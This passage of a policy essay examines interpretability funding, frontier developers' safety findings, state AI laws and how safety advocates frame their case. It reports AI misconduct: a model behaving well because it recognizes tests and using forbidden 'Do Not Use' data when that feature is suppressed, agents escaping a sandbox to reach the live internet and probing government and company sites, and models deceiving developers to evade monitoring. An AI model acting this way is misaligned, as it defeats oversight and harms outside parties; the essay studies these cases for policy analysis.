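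The researchers had no product to withdraw, so the main response was better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that search a dataset for particular shortcuts. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in one popular COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software for checking images before training. It describes shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically useful models.

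### What developers found inside frontier models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes an investigation into whether the model used a comparable shortcut, behaving well because it recognized that it was being tested. A model that does this may behave worse in real use, just as the X-ray networks did worse on images from new hospitals.

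The researchers compared the model's features at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that some of the features that grew stronger represented concepts such as "fake or suspicious content." These features were active when the model read scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. When the researchers suppressed them while an automated auditor tested the model, the model remarked less often that it was being tested, and in some settings it misbehaved more.

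In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and could improve its score by using private data marked "Do Not Use." It normally refused, but when researchers suppressed its "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

Anthropic did not find more misconduct in any of these experiments than its earlier models had shown. The features explained little of the model's ordinary behavior, and only weakly predicted which of its 1,000 responses to 100 tempting scenarios would be misaligned. The result does not show that the model was plotting, since recognizing a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Suppressing the feature may also have made the model less alert to anything suspicious, including wrongdoing.

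The finding still weakened the evidence for the model's safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to recognizing tests. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 but chose not to publish full results from one set of tests because the model so often wrote that it recognized them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust those results to represent behavior in real extreme situations.

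In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company described the effects on behavior as modest so far but considered the trend worth watching.

Anthropic released all three models, and there is no public sign that a finding about their internals delayed or limited any of them. The decision to release Sonnet 4.5 was defensible because, even with the features suppressed, the model did about as well as earlier ones already on sale. This resembles the FDA's clearance of devices equivalent to existing ones, and it has the same weakness, since the comparison does not reveal whether the older product was safe enough. The public record is also incomplete because developers publish these reports when they release a model, so outsiders might never hear of a finding that led a company to abandon one.

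### What did delay models

Dangerous capabilities have had clearer effects on deployment. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Axios also reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, in June.

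OpenAI also halted training that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause to strengthen research environments and monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, partly from smaller runs.

The incident that affected more models began on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.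 OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access.

The public announcement of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

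The September incident was easier to act on than Anthropic's finding about test recognition. OpenAI had relied on a specific assumption that proved false, and nobody had to interpret the model's activations to discover this. By contrast, a feature that weakly predicts misconduct does not establish at what point a company should stop.

Developers could make such findings more decisive by setting a limit in advance. Before testing a model, for example, a company could commit to delaying its release if suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested raised the rate of serious misconduct by more than two percentage points. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the incident, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The commitment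 could be part of that documentation.

### Who investigates and who can act

The people who find a flaw cannot always act on it, and the people who can may lose money by doing so.

| Case | Who investigated | Who controlled publication | Who could act | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia models | Project researchers and doctors | The researchers | The project team | A simpler model replaced the neural networks |
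| COVID-19 models | University researchers | The researchers | Developers and hospitals | Better checks on data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic and outside testers | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | Release |
| OpenAI's September incident | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | A pause, then tighter security |
| New drugs | The manufacturer, with outside monitors | Mostly the manufacturer, with some legal duties | The FDA | Approval or refusal |

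The medical researchers had no frontier product to sell. The pneumonia project aimed to reduce costs without harming patients, so rejecting the most accurate model could still serve its purpose. DeGrave and colleagues worked mainly with public images and didn't need any company's permission to publish, but they had no authority over anyone's product.

A frontier developer usually commissions the work itself, sees the results, and decides what to publish and what to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates some of these roles. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. This is better than leaving everything to the product team, but all three bodies belong to OpenAI. In a policy statement calling for a public framework, the company itself wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their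 own rules for managing these risks.

Money affects these decisions too. In August 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A delay could also let a competitor release first. Anthropic said at the time that a pause was unnecessary if its safeguards held. Companies can also benefit from candor, which may help explain why Anthropic published results that made its safety tests look less reliable. A company is more likely to publish an awkward finding when it can still release the model.

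Outsiders are more likely to discover a containment failure than a flaw in a model's internals, because an agent that attacks a website can leave traces on someone else's computer. Condon reports that the evaluator Transluce described a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI, though the company had not confirmed this. A model's internal representation that it is being tested leaves no such trace, so outsiders need access to the weights or have to wait for the developer to tell them.

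Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but they can't approve their own drugs. A manufacturer has to persuade the FDA that a drug is safe and effective, so missing evidence counts against approval. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Pfizer ended a trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib in 2006 after 82 patients taking it with a standard treatment had died, compared with 51 taking the standard treatment alone.

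Even this system did not ensure that doctors heard about bad results. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. The FDA could still use the unfavorable results when deciding on approval. Frontier AI has the same publication problem but no equivalent approval decision, so funding more research would not by itself give anyone the power to act on the findings.

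### Whether an adoption program would count a rejection as success

A program that measured only deployments would count the rejection of the pneumonia networks as a failure, even though fewer deployments can leave people better off, as in the earlier decision example. Officials who have promised faster adoption might therefore fund tools that repair models before tools that might disqualify them, without suppressing any result. AI Forge also has no published rule for acting on its projects' findings.

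The best reply is CNAS's argument, which uses Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples, that preventing failures protects later adoption. If the pneumonia networks had entered a trial and asthma patients had died, hospitals might have distrusted machine learning for years.

This reply holds only if accidents deter enough other users. Suppose each rejection prevents one deployment, and a defective system has a 5 percent chance of causing a public accident. If every rejected system is defective, an accident must deter more than 20 other deployments for rejections to increase adoption overall. If only about 22 percent are defective, as in the earlier example's 3 percent case, an accident must deter more than about 92. Deterrence on that scale is plausible after a deadly failure in a hospital or a power grid, but much less so after an error in an office chatbot.

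The incidents of 2026 have not clearly had such an effect. Pentagon staff, for example, were still using GenAI.mil heavily in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the startup Hugging Face. Condon reported that President Trump responded to the growing list of incidents by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes." A disaster that killed people might change this quickly. But if officials see adoption continue after failures, an argument based only on adoption gives them less reason to prevent the next one.

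Canceled deployments are also easier to count than avoided accidents, which are hard to credit to anyone. An agency could therefore judge interpretability research by whether it improved decisions, including decisions to reject a system. Orgad and colleagues' standard for actionable findings already allows for this. Before a project starts, the agency would need to record which result would stop a purchase and name the official responsible for stopping it.

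## Whether interpretability funding replaces binding regulation

An agency can commit itself to act on a bad finding, but only a law can require a developer to do so. The Trump administration has funded research into how AI models work while trying to stop states from passing such laws. This combination raises the suspicion that the research is meant to replace rules.

### Substitution and complementarity

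Substitution means a government funds research to avoid or delay rules. Complementarity means research makes rules workable, for example by producing a test that a law can refer to. The grants look the same in both cases, so distinguishing substitution from complementarity requires other evidence.

If interpretability funding replaces binding regulation, officials would cite unfinished research as a reason to wait, and rules would stall without anyone saying which result would end the wait. If funding complements regulation, the people writing rules would ask researchers for particular tests and then use them. The two policies could also be unrelated, since a government may like research and dislike regulation for separate reasons. Even research that officials fund in good faith can give legislators an excuse for delay.

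### Federal action against state AI laws

The Action Plan recommends withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome AI regulations," while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws." Congress had recently removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the administration was now seeking a similar effect through funding. He expected the strength of the deterrent to depend on how broadly officials interpret "AI-related."

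President Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary was to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. States with onerous laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
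- Agencies were to consider withholding other grants from states with conflicting laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center, whose August audit mentions no lawsuit against a state.

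An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended in March that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and create no new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an earlier attempt to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill failed after opposition from both parties.

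Neither the order nor the framework mentions interpretability. Trump's stated objections are that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that states are regulating beyond their borders. Those objections would still apply if researchers understood the models perfectly. If the administration were using research as an excuse, one would expect to find that excuse in these documents.

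Groups that welcomed the research did not accept the restrictions in exchange for it. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the interpretability investment but warned that the funding provision could penalize states with stronger safety or transparency laws. *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, called the interpretability steps modest given the risks. It also compared the funding provision to earlier federal efforts to influence states with money, which conservatives had opposed.

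### How demands for evidence can delay rules

Officials can also delay rules without funding any research, by asking for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such delays can leave policymakers knowing less. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later come up in court. A legislature that wants evidence before it requires disclosure may therefore be waiting for evidence that only disclosure would produce.

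Casper and colleagues compare these demands to the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay." In 1990, Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action.

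Tobacco is the closest parallel to interpretability because the industry both called for research and paid for it. In 1954, American cigarette companies promised to fund studies of smoking and health. For years they argued that statistics linking smoking to cancer proved little as long as nobody knew the mechanism, and Congress did not require a warning on cigarette packs until 1965. Someone could similarly argue that regulators must understand a model's internals before acting on its record of misbehavior.

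The comparison has limits. By 1965, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths, whereas the worst AI catastrophes that legislators worry about have not happened. Casper and colleagues also compare the 1965 testimony with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The similar wording doesn't prove bad faith, since those members may have sincerely thought the bill was bad.

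Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce information. They list 15 process goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States fully met only one of these goals in February 2025, which was having a national AI institute.

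### What the states passed

California's experience fits this distinction well. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science, and asked a group of experts for a report. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had co-written an article calling for more evidence, which Casper and colleagues criticize for not saying how much would be enough. The group still recommended transparency rules, and in September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill that includes such rules.

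New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws use the same core template. State laws for frontier developers therefore vary less than Trump's order suggests.

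| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the others from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

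None of the three laws appears to require interpretability evidence. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and largely leaves the methods to them. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), an Illinois framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer could use interpretability for several of these or ignore it.

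One duty, incident reporting, does give developers a reason to look inside their models. In California, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer that reads only the model's output could miss it. Illinois's law follows California's definitions closely, so it probably covers the same case.

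### What an Illinois auditor could use

From January 1, 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must have an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. Each developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit.

Suppose a company's framework promises to run an activation probe on everything its internal AI agents do, and to have a person read each flagged exchange within a day. An auditor could check this without understanding the model, by searching the logs for periods when the probe was off, inserting test exchanges that the probe should flag, and comparing the times of the flags with the times of the reviews. If the framework does not mention interpretability, the auditor has no such promise to check. The law gives companies some reason to be vague, because a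 company can fail an audit if it promises to catch 95 percent of dangerous exchanges, but hardly can if it promises "appropriate monitoring."

An auditor would usually need a model's weights to investigate its internals directly, and the field has no agreed standards for judging the results, as Orgad and colleagues note. The Illinois law sets terms for auditors' access, but checking compliance may require only documents, logs and interviews. The best tool in the AuditBench comparison worked with text alone, so an auditor with limited time might start with text anyway.

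AI Forge could help, since its goals include common standards and credible benchmarks. Twelve-month projects that started in early 2027 would finish before the first Illinois audits. Funding and regulation would complement each other in this case, but no public plan connects the program to the audits, and the administration wants Congress to override such state laws.

### Fixing the wrong test in law

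Supporters of growth have a strong argument about timing. If legislators mandate a test before the science has settled, they may choose a bad one that everyone then has to keep using. A 2017 law requiring explanations from image classifiers could easily have specified Guided Backpropagation, which failed randomization tests a year later. A 2024 law might have required audits with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team made a lower priority the next year.

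Suppose a law requires developers to use a particular interpretability test. If a better test arrives in three years and the legislature takes ten to amend the law, developers will spend seven years on an inferior test. Their best engineers may have to work on compliance, and customers may treat a passing result as proof of safety. Developers would also have reason to train models to pass, which can make even a good test less informative. A bad test would keep sound systems that fail it off the market, while foreign competitors may not have to take it. Amodei's 2025 essay opposed mandatory interpretability tests for a similar reason, though it favored requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

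The compute threshold in the state laws may become outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model with fewer. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are poor measures of risk, but defend them for process rules because a mistake means that some company does unnecessary paperwork. That defense is reasonable for harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't address dangerous models below it.

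The argument about timing works best against laws that require a particular interpretability test, which none of the three states has passed. A duty to publish a framework or report an incident within 72 hours does not depend on mature interpretability, and OpenAI, for example, could have reported its September containment failure without it. Incident reports could also help interpretability researchers, who often have to practice on flaws they planted themselves.

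Disclosure has weaknesses too. A company cannot report deception that it never detected, and a published framework can still be poor. Developers may also fear that the information they disclose will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen because policymakers found the evidence persuasive. That answer should satisfy the public, but it won't reassure a company deciding how much to write down. The administration has not treated disclosure as harmless either, since Trump's order told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that compel too much of it.

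### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed federal rules that go well beyond disclosure. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. None of the proposed measures requires interpretability to improve first, although evaluators inside a company could more easily get the access that most interpretability methods need.

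David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation for their own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

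The suspicion is reasonable, but whether it is right depends on the details of the law. New York requires safety frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a similar limit in federal law would exempt that start-up. A power to block training would also affect the companies with the strongest models first, including Anthropic. A waiting period is harder to judge, because it could protect the leaders if it slowed their closest competitors as well. Companies can also influence research programs for their own benefit, and eight of them helped choose AI Forge's challenges.

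Members of Congress have also proposed replacing state AI rules with binding federal rules, rather than with research. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, whose table of contents pairs preemption with transparency duties and independent audits. Its sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

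### Motive and effect

There is little evidence that the administration funded interpretability to avoid regulation. The Action Plan recommends both research and pressure on states, but gives a separate reason for each, and the moratorium had failed in Congress before the plan came out. A preference for growth is enough to explain both policies. Stronger evidence would be testimony or a memo in which an official opposed a rule because interpretability research was under way, but none seems to be public.

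The funding has not stopped states from legislating either. All three governors signed their laws after the Action Plan, and Hochul and Pritzker also signed after Trump's order. California and New York did drop their proposed bans on releasing unreasonably risky models. Doubts about the evidence contributed to California's decision, but Newsom vetoed the bill ten months before the Action Plan, so the plan's research program cannot have caused the veto.

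Little evidence so far shows that interpretability funding complements binding regulation. No state law relies on interpretability findings, and AI Forge had announced no projects by the autumn of 2026. Funding could still replace regulation without anyone planning it. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, federal research and companies' voluntary commitments would be most of what remained.

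## Whether safety advocates should argue from reliability and competitiveness

Officials' reasons for funding research matter more if research is one of the government's few responses to AI risk. Several groups that worry about AI escaping human control asked the White House for this kind of research mainly on the grounds of reliability and American leadership. That argument may win funding that a warning about catastrophe would not, but it may also affect which research gets funded.

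### How advocates worded their requests

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) advised the White House on the coming Action Plan. ARI warned that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic, but it based its case for reliability on adoption. It argued that businesses will fully embrace AI only once it avoids major errors, that this will take scientific breakthroughs, and that China may make them first. ARI called trustworthy AI "a nonpartisan research goal." The Action Plan's passage on interpretability also links breakthroughs to fuller use of AI, but only in national security.

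In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, put its requests under the heading "Build trust in American AI." It proposed research centers for explainability and related subjects, and presented work on security and reliability as a way to encourage consumers. Worries about the models themselves appear mostly in a table of research topics, which include deceptive behavior and models that copy themselves out of their developer's control. IAPS was plainer in *Response to OSTP RFI*, its advice on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, where it promised trillions of dollars in growth and also warned that more autonomous systems "may become deceptive or even misaligned."

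A fellow in an AI safety program wrote the FAS memo, whose title includes the phrase "U.S. Technological Leadership." The memo describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety and mentions scheming models, but only in a short paragraph on what else could go wrong.

The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) was much blunter. The group warned that a total loss of control could kill millions of people, and its first request was for outside security audits of advanced AI. It also asked NSF to speed up its explainability research.

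The White House therefore received requests for similar research that gave both reasons. It adopted the research but left out loss of control. There is no public evidence that any of these documents led to the passage. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, and NSCAI had published the adoption argument four years earlier.

The groups welcomed the research program they had wanted, though the government did not share all their reasons for wanting it. ARI described interpretability as "at the heart" of the plan, which overstates the role of such a short passage. At IAPS, Joe O'Brien called the program "great to see" and hoped it would cover subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI agents interact. But O'Brien and a colleague, Oliver Guest, also wrote that the plan's focus on beating China downplays the danger from a possible shared competitor, powerful AI that no human controls.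 Another IAPS researcher thought the plan included too little on transparency from American developers.

### What the framing can win

The reliability argument can appeal to an official who dismisses talk of catastrophe but still wants a targeting system that works. Competition with China may persuade even more people in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

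The adoption argument has also survived a change of president, unlike the 2023 plan's mention of existential risk. However, the July 2026 priorities memo no longer includes interpretability, so the argument's survival does not guarantee continued funding.

The best reason for safety advocates to argue from reliability and competitiveness is that the same tool can often improve both reliability and safety. A method that traces why an agent misread an order might also reveal that an agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. AI Forge already invites some work on misalignment, and a safety researcher who wins an award for that work loses little by accepting DARPA's reason for funding it.

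### What experiments on framing found

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment closest to real lobbying. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information. Some stressed economic and geopolitical competition, while others stressed social and ethical harm, such as a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. A control group received only basic facts about the organization behind the emails.

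Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control group, about as much as expert information did. Arguments about competition and ethics worked equally well regardless of the legislator's party, which is evidence against the idea that politicians respond only to competitiveness. But Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and webinar attendance, which show interest rather than support. A wrongful arrest is also a far more familiar harm than a loss of control over AI.

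An earlier experiment on the public, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China. Most did little to change people's policy preferences. The exception, a warning about the risks of such a race, reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Messages about existential risk did badly in a test from October 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages on six themes would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. A message got a negative score if people picked it as least compelling more often than as most compelling.

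Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one might persuade many people. The test shows that extinction is a weak opening for a petition, but it didn't include reliability or competitiveness, so it doesn't show that either would be a better one.

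A real incident may change the ranking. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

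Engagious gives no figures for the size of this effect. The researchers also made other changes between rounds, including openly acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the effect. But the result makes sense, because conservatives had been asked to trust technology executives about the future and were now judging something that had happened. In both rounds, they preferred specific measures, such as incident reports and a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

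None of these experiments tested how to persuade a few federal officials to fund research, which was the choice safety advocates faced in 2025. Researchers could test this better by sending congressional staff the same interpretability proposal with different reasons for funding it, then recording which version led to a meeting or a budget request.

### What voters say they want

Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans will listen to warnings about AI risk. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The survey's description of those standards mentioned preventing AI from evading human control. Eighty-four percent agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two to six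 points on the main safety questions. Across eight wordings of a question about federal oversight, support was lowest, at 59 percent, for national security testing of the most capable models.

The 84 percent figure is probably too high, because the institute advocates AI regulation and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The question that offered a choice between standards and no rules is better evidence because respondents had to reject one of the options.

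Voters also seem willing to put safety ahead of competition. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned this risk. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar result from a survey commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups, which has its own interest in restricting AI.

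People outside the United States share this preference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. On average, respondents in every country preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, and the preference held for AI in the military, policing and the workplace.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, however, concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. These results can be consistent with the others, because RAND asked people to rate leadership by itself, and someone can value leadership while valuing safety more. Given Pew's party gap, competitiveness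 appears to divide voters more than safety does, so it may be a weaker argument for advocates who want to appeal to both parties.

These polls are still little help in working out how to win a research grant. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and officials can more easily ignore opinions that don't decide votes. None of the poll questions described here was about funding interpretability. The polls weaken the claim that risk arguments cannot win public support, but the adoption argument may still work better in a meeting at OSTP.

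### What the framing can cost

Funders who want adoption may choose research that improves products. Suppose one team proposes to study why an AI agent mishandles supply orders, and another proposes to study whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. A council looking for faster adoption has an obvious reason to pick the first. The commentary in Insurance Journal argued that the government must pay for research on far more capable systems because that research is less lucrative in the short run. A program built around adoption could neglect that work too.

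The research might also speed up AI development, which advocates have presented as a benefit. FAS wrote that understanding AI systems could lead to breakthroughs in designing them, and Bau and colleagues called interpretability "the key to mastery" in earlier technologies. For someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, this faster development would be a drawback.

Faster adoption can cancel out a safety gain even if the models themselves do not improve. If a tool reduces the chance of a serious accident per deployment by a fraction *r* and increases the number of deployments by a fraction *g*, the expected number of accidents changes by a factor of

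(1 − r)(1 + g)

If the risk per deployment falls by 30 percent and deployments grow by 50 percent, accidents rise by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Accidents fall only if deployments grow by less than about 43 percent. Society might accept more accidents in return for the benefits of more AI, as it does with cars, but it should not if one of the accidents could be irreversible.

Advocates could also lose credibility if officials decide that they hid their real reasons, though choosing which true reason to put first is ordinary persuasion. This charge mostly doesn't apply to the groups that advised the White House. ARI named catastrophic risks in the same letter, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) advertises its program openly in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

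Some published strategies are easier for an opponent to use against safety advocates. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that existential risk is real and propose mobilizing people around jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI risks generally. Engagious planned to start with people's present concerns, use the credibility this earned to raise catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. Both groups may care about all of these problems, but a critic could quote either document as evidence that advocates raise everyday concerns only to draw people in.

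Advocates can check their own honesty by asking whether they would still want the research if it didn't speed adoption. Many safety researchers would, and they should say so now, because the admission will look like an excuse if it comes after DARPA's hypothesis has failed.

The argument also gives officials no reason to stop using a popular system when a finding counts against it. Competitiveness is worse than reliability here, because someone who cares about winning a race may see any delay as a defeat, while someone who cares about reliability can at least object to a system that fails. Transformer warns that the race narrative also undermines international cooperation. For example, Guest and O'Brien at IAPS suggested that the United States and China agree to keep models reasoning in human language, which makes them easier to control. Advocates who have promoted research as a way to beat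 China will find it harder to ask for that agreement.

### After the politics changed

In September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," without giving details.

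This weakens the case for avoiding the subject of risk, since the official whose opinion matters most now talks about it himself. It does not show that advocates' warnings worked, because the change came after a summer of serious incidents, which fits Engagious's focus group findings. Trump's condition about China also keeps competitiveness relevant. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation." An advocate who drops the adoption argument altogether would be relying on a change of tone that is only weeks old.

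The incidents also make it easier to argue from reliability and safety at once. A model that breaks out of a test environment is unreliable by any buyer's standard and a small example of what safety researchers fear. An advocate can describe it the same way to a general and to a skeptic of regulation.

Stating both reasons is more useful if advocates also ask for funding terms that make sense under either:

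| Term | Reason based on adoption | Reason based on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams publish failed tests as well as successes | Buyers avoid tools that do not work | Developers do not rely on a monitor that misses deception |
| Independent researchers can examine closed models | Buyers get an assessment that the seller did not write | Outsiders can find dangers the developer missed |
| Some money goes to work that companies neglect | Public money does not replace private money | Long-term research on misalignment continues |

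Officials can accept all of these terms without believing in catastrophic risk from AI. Bau and colleagues have already argued for access on the grounds that it would support American dominance. AI Forge's preference for open-source code is a first step toward publication, but a team can release working code without reporting where its method failed.

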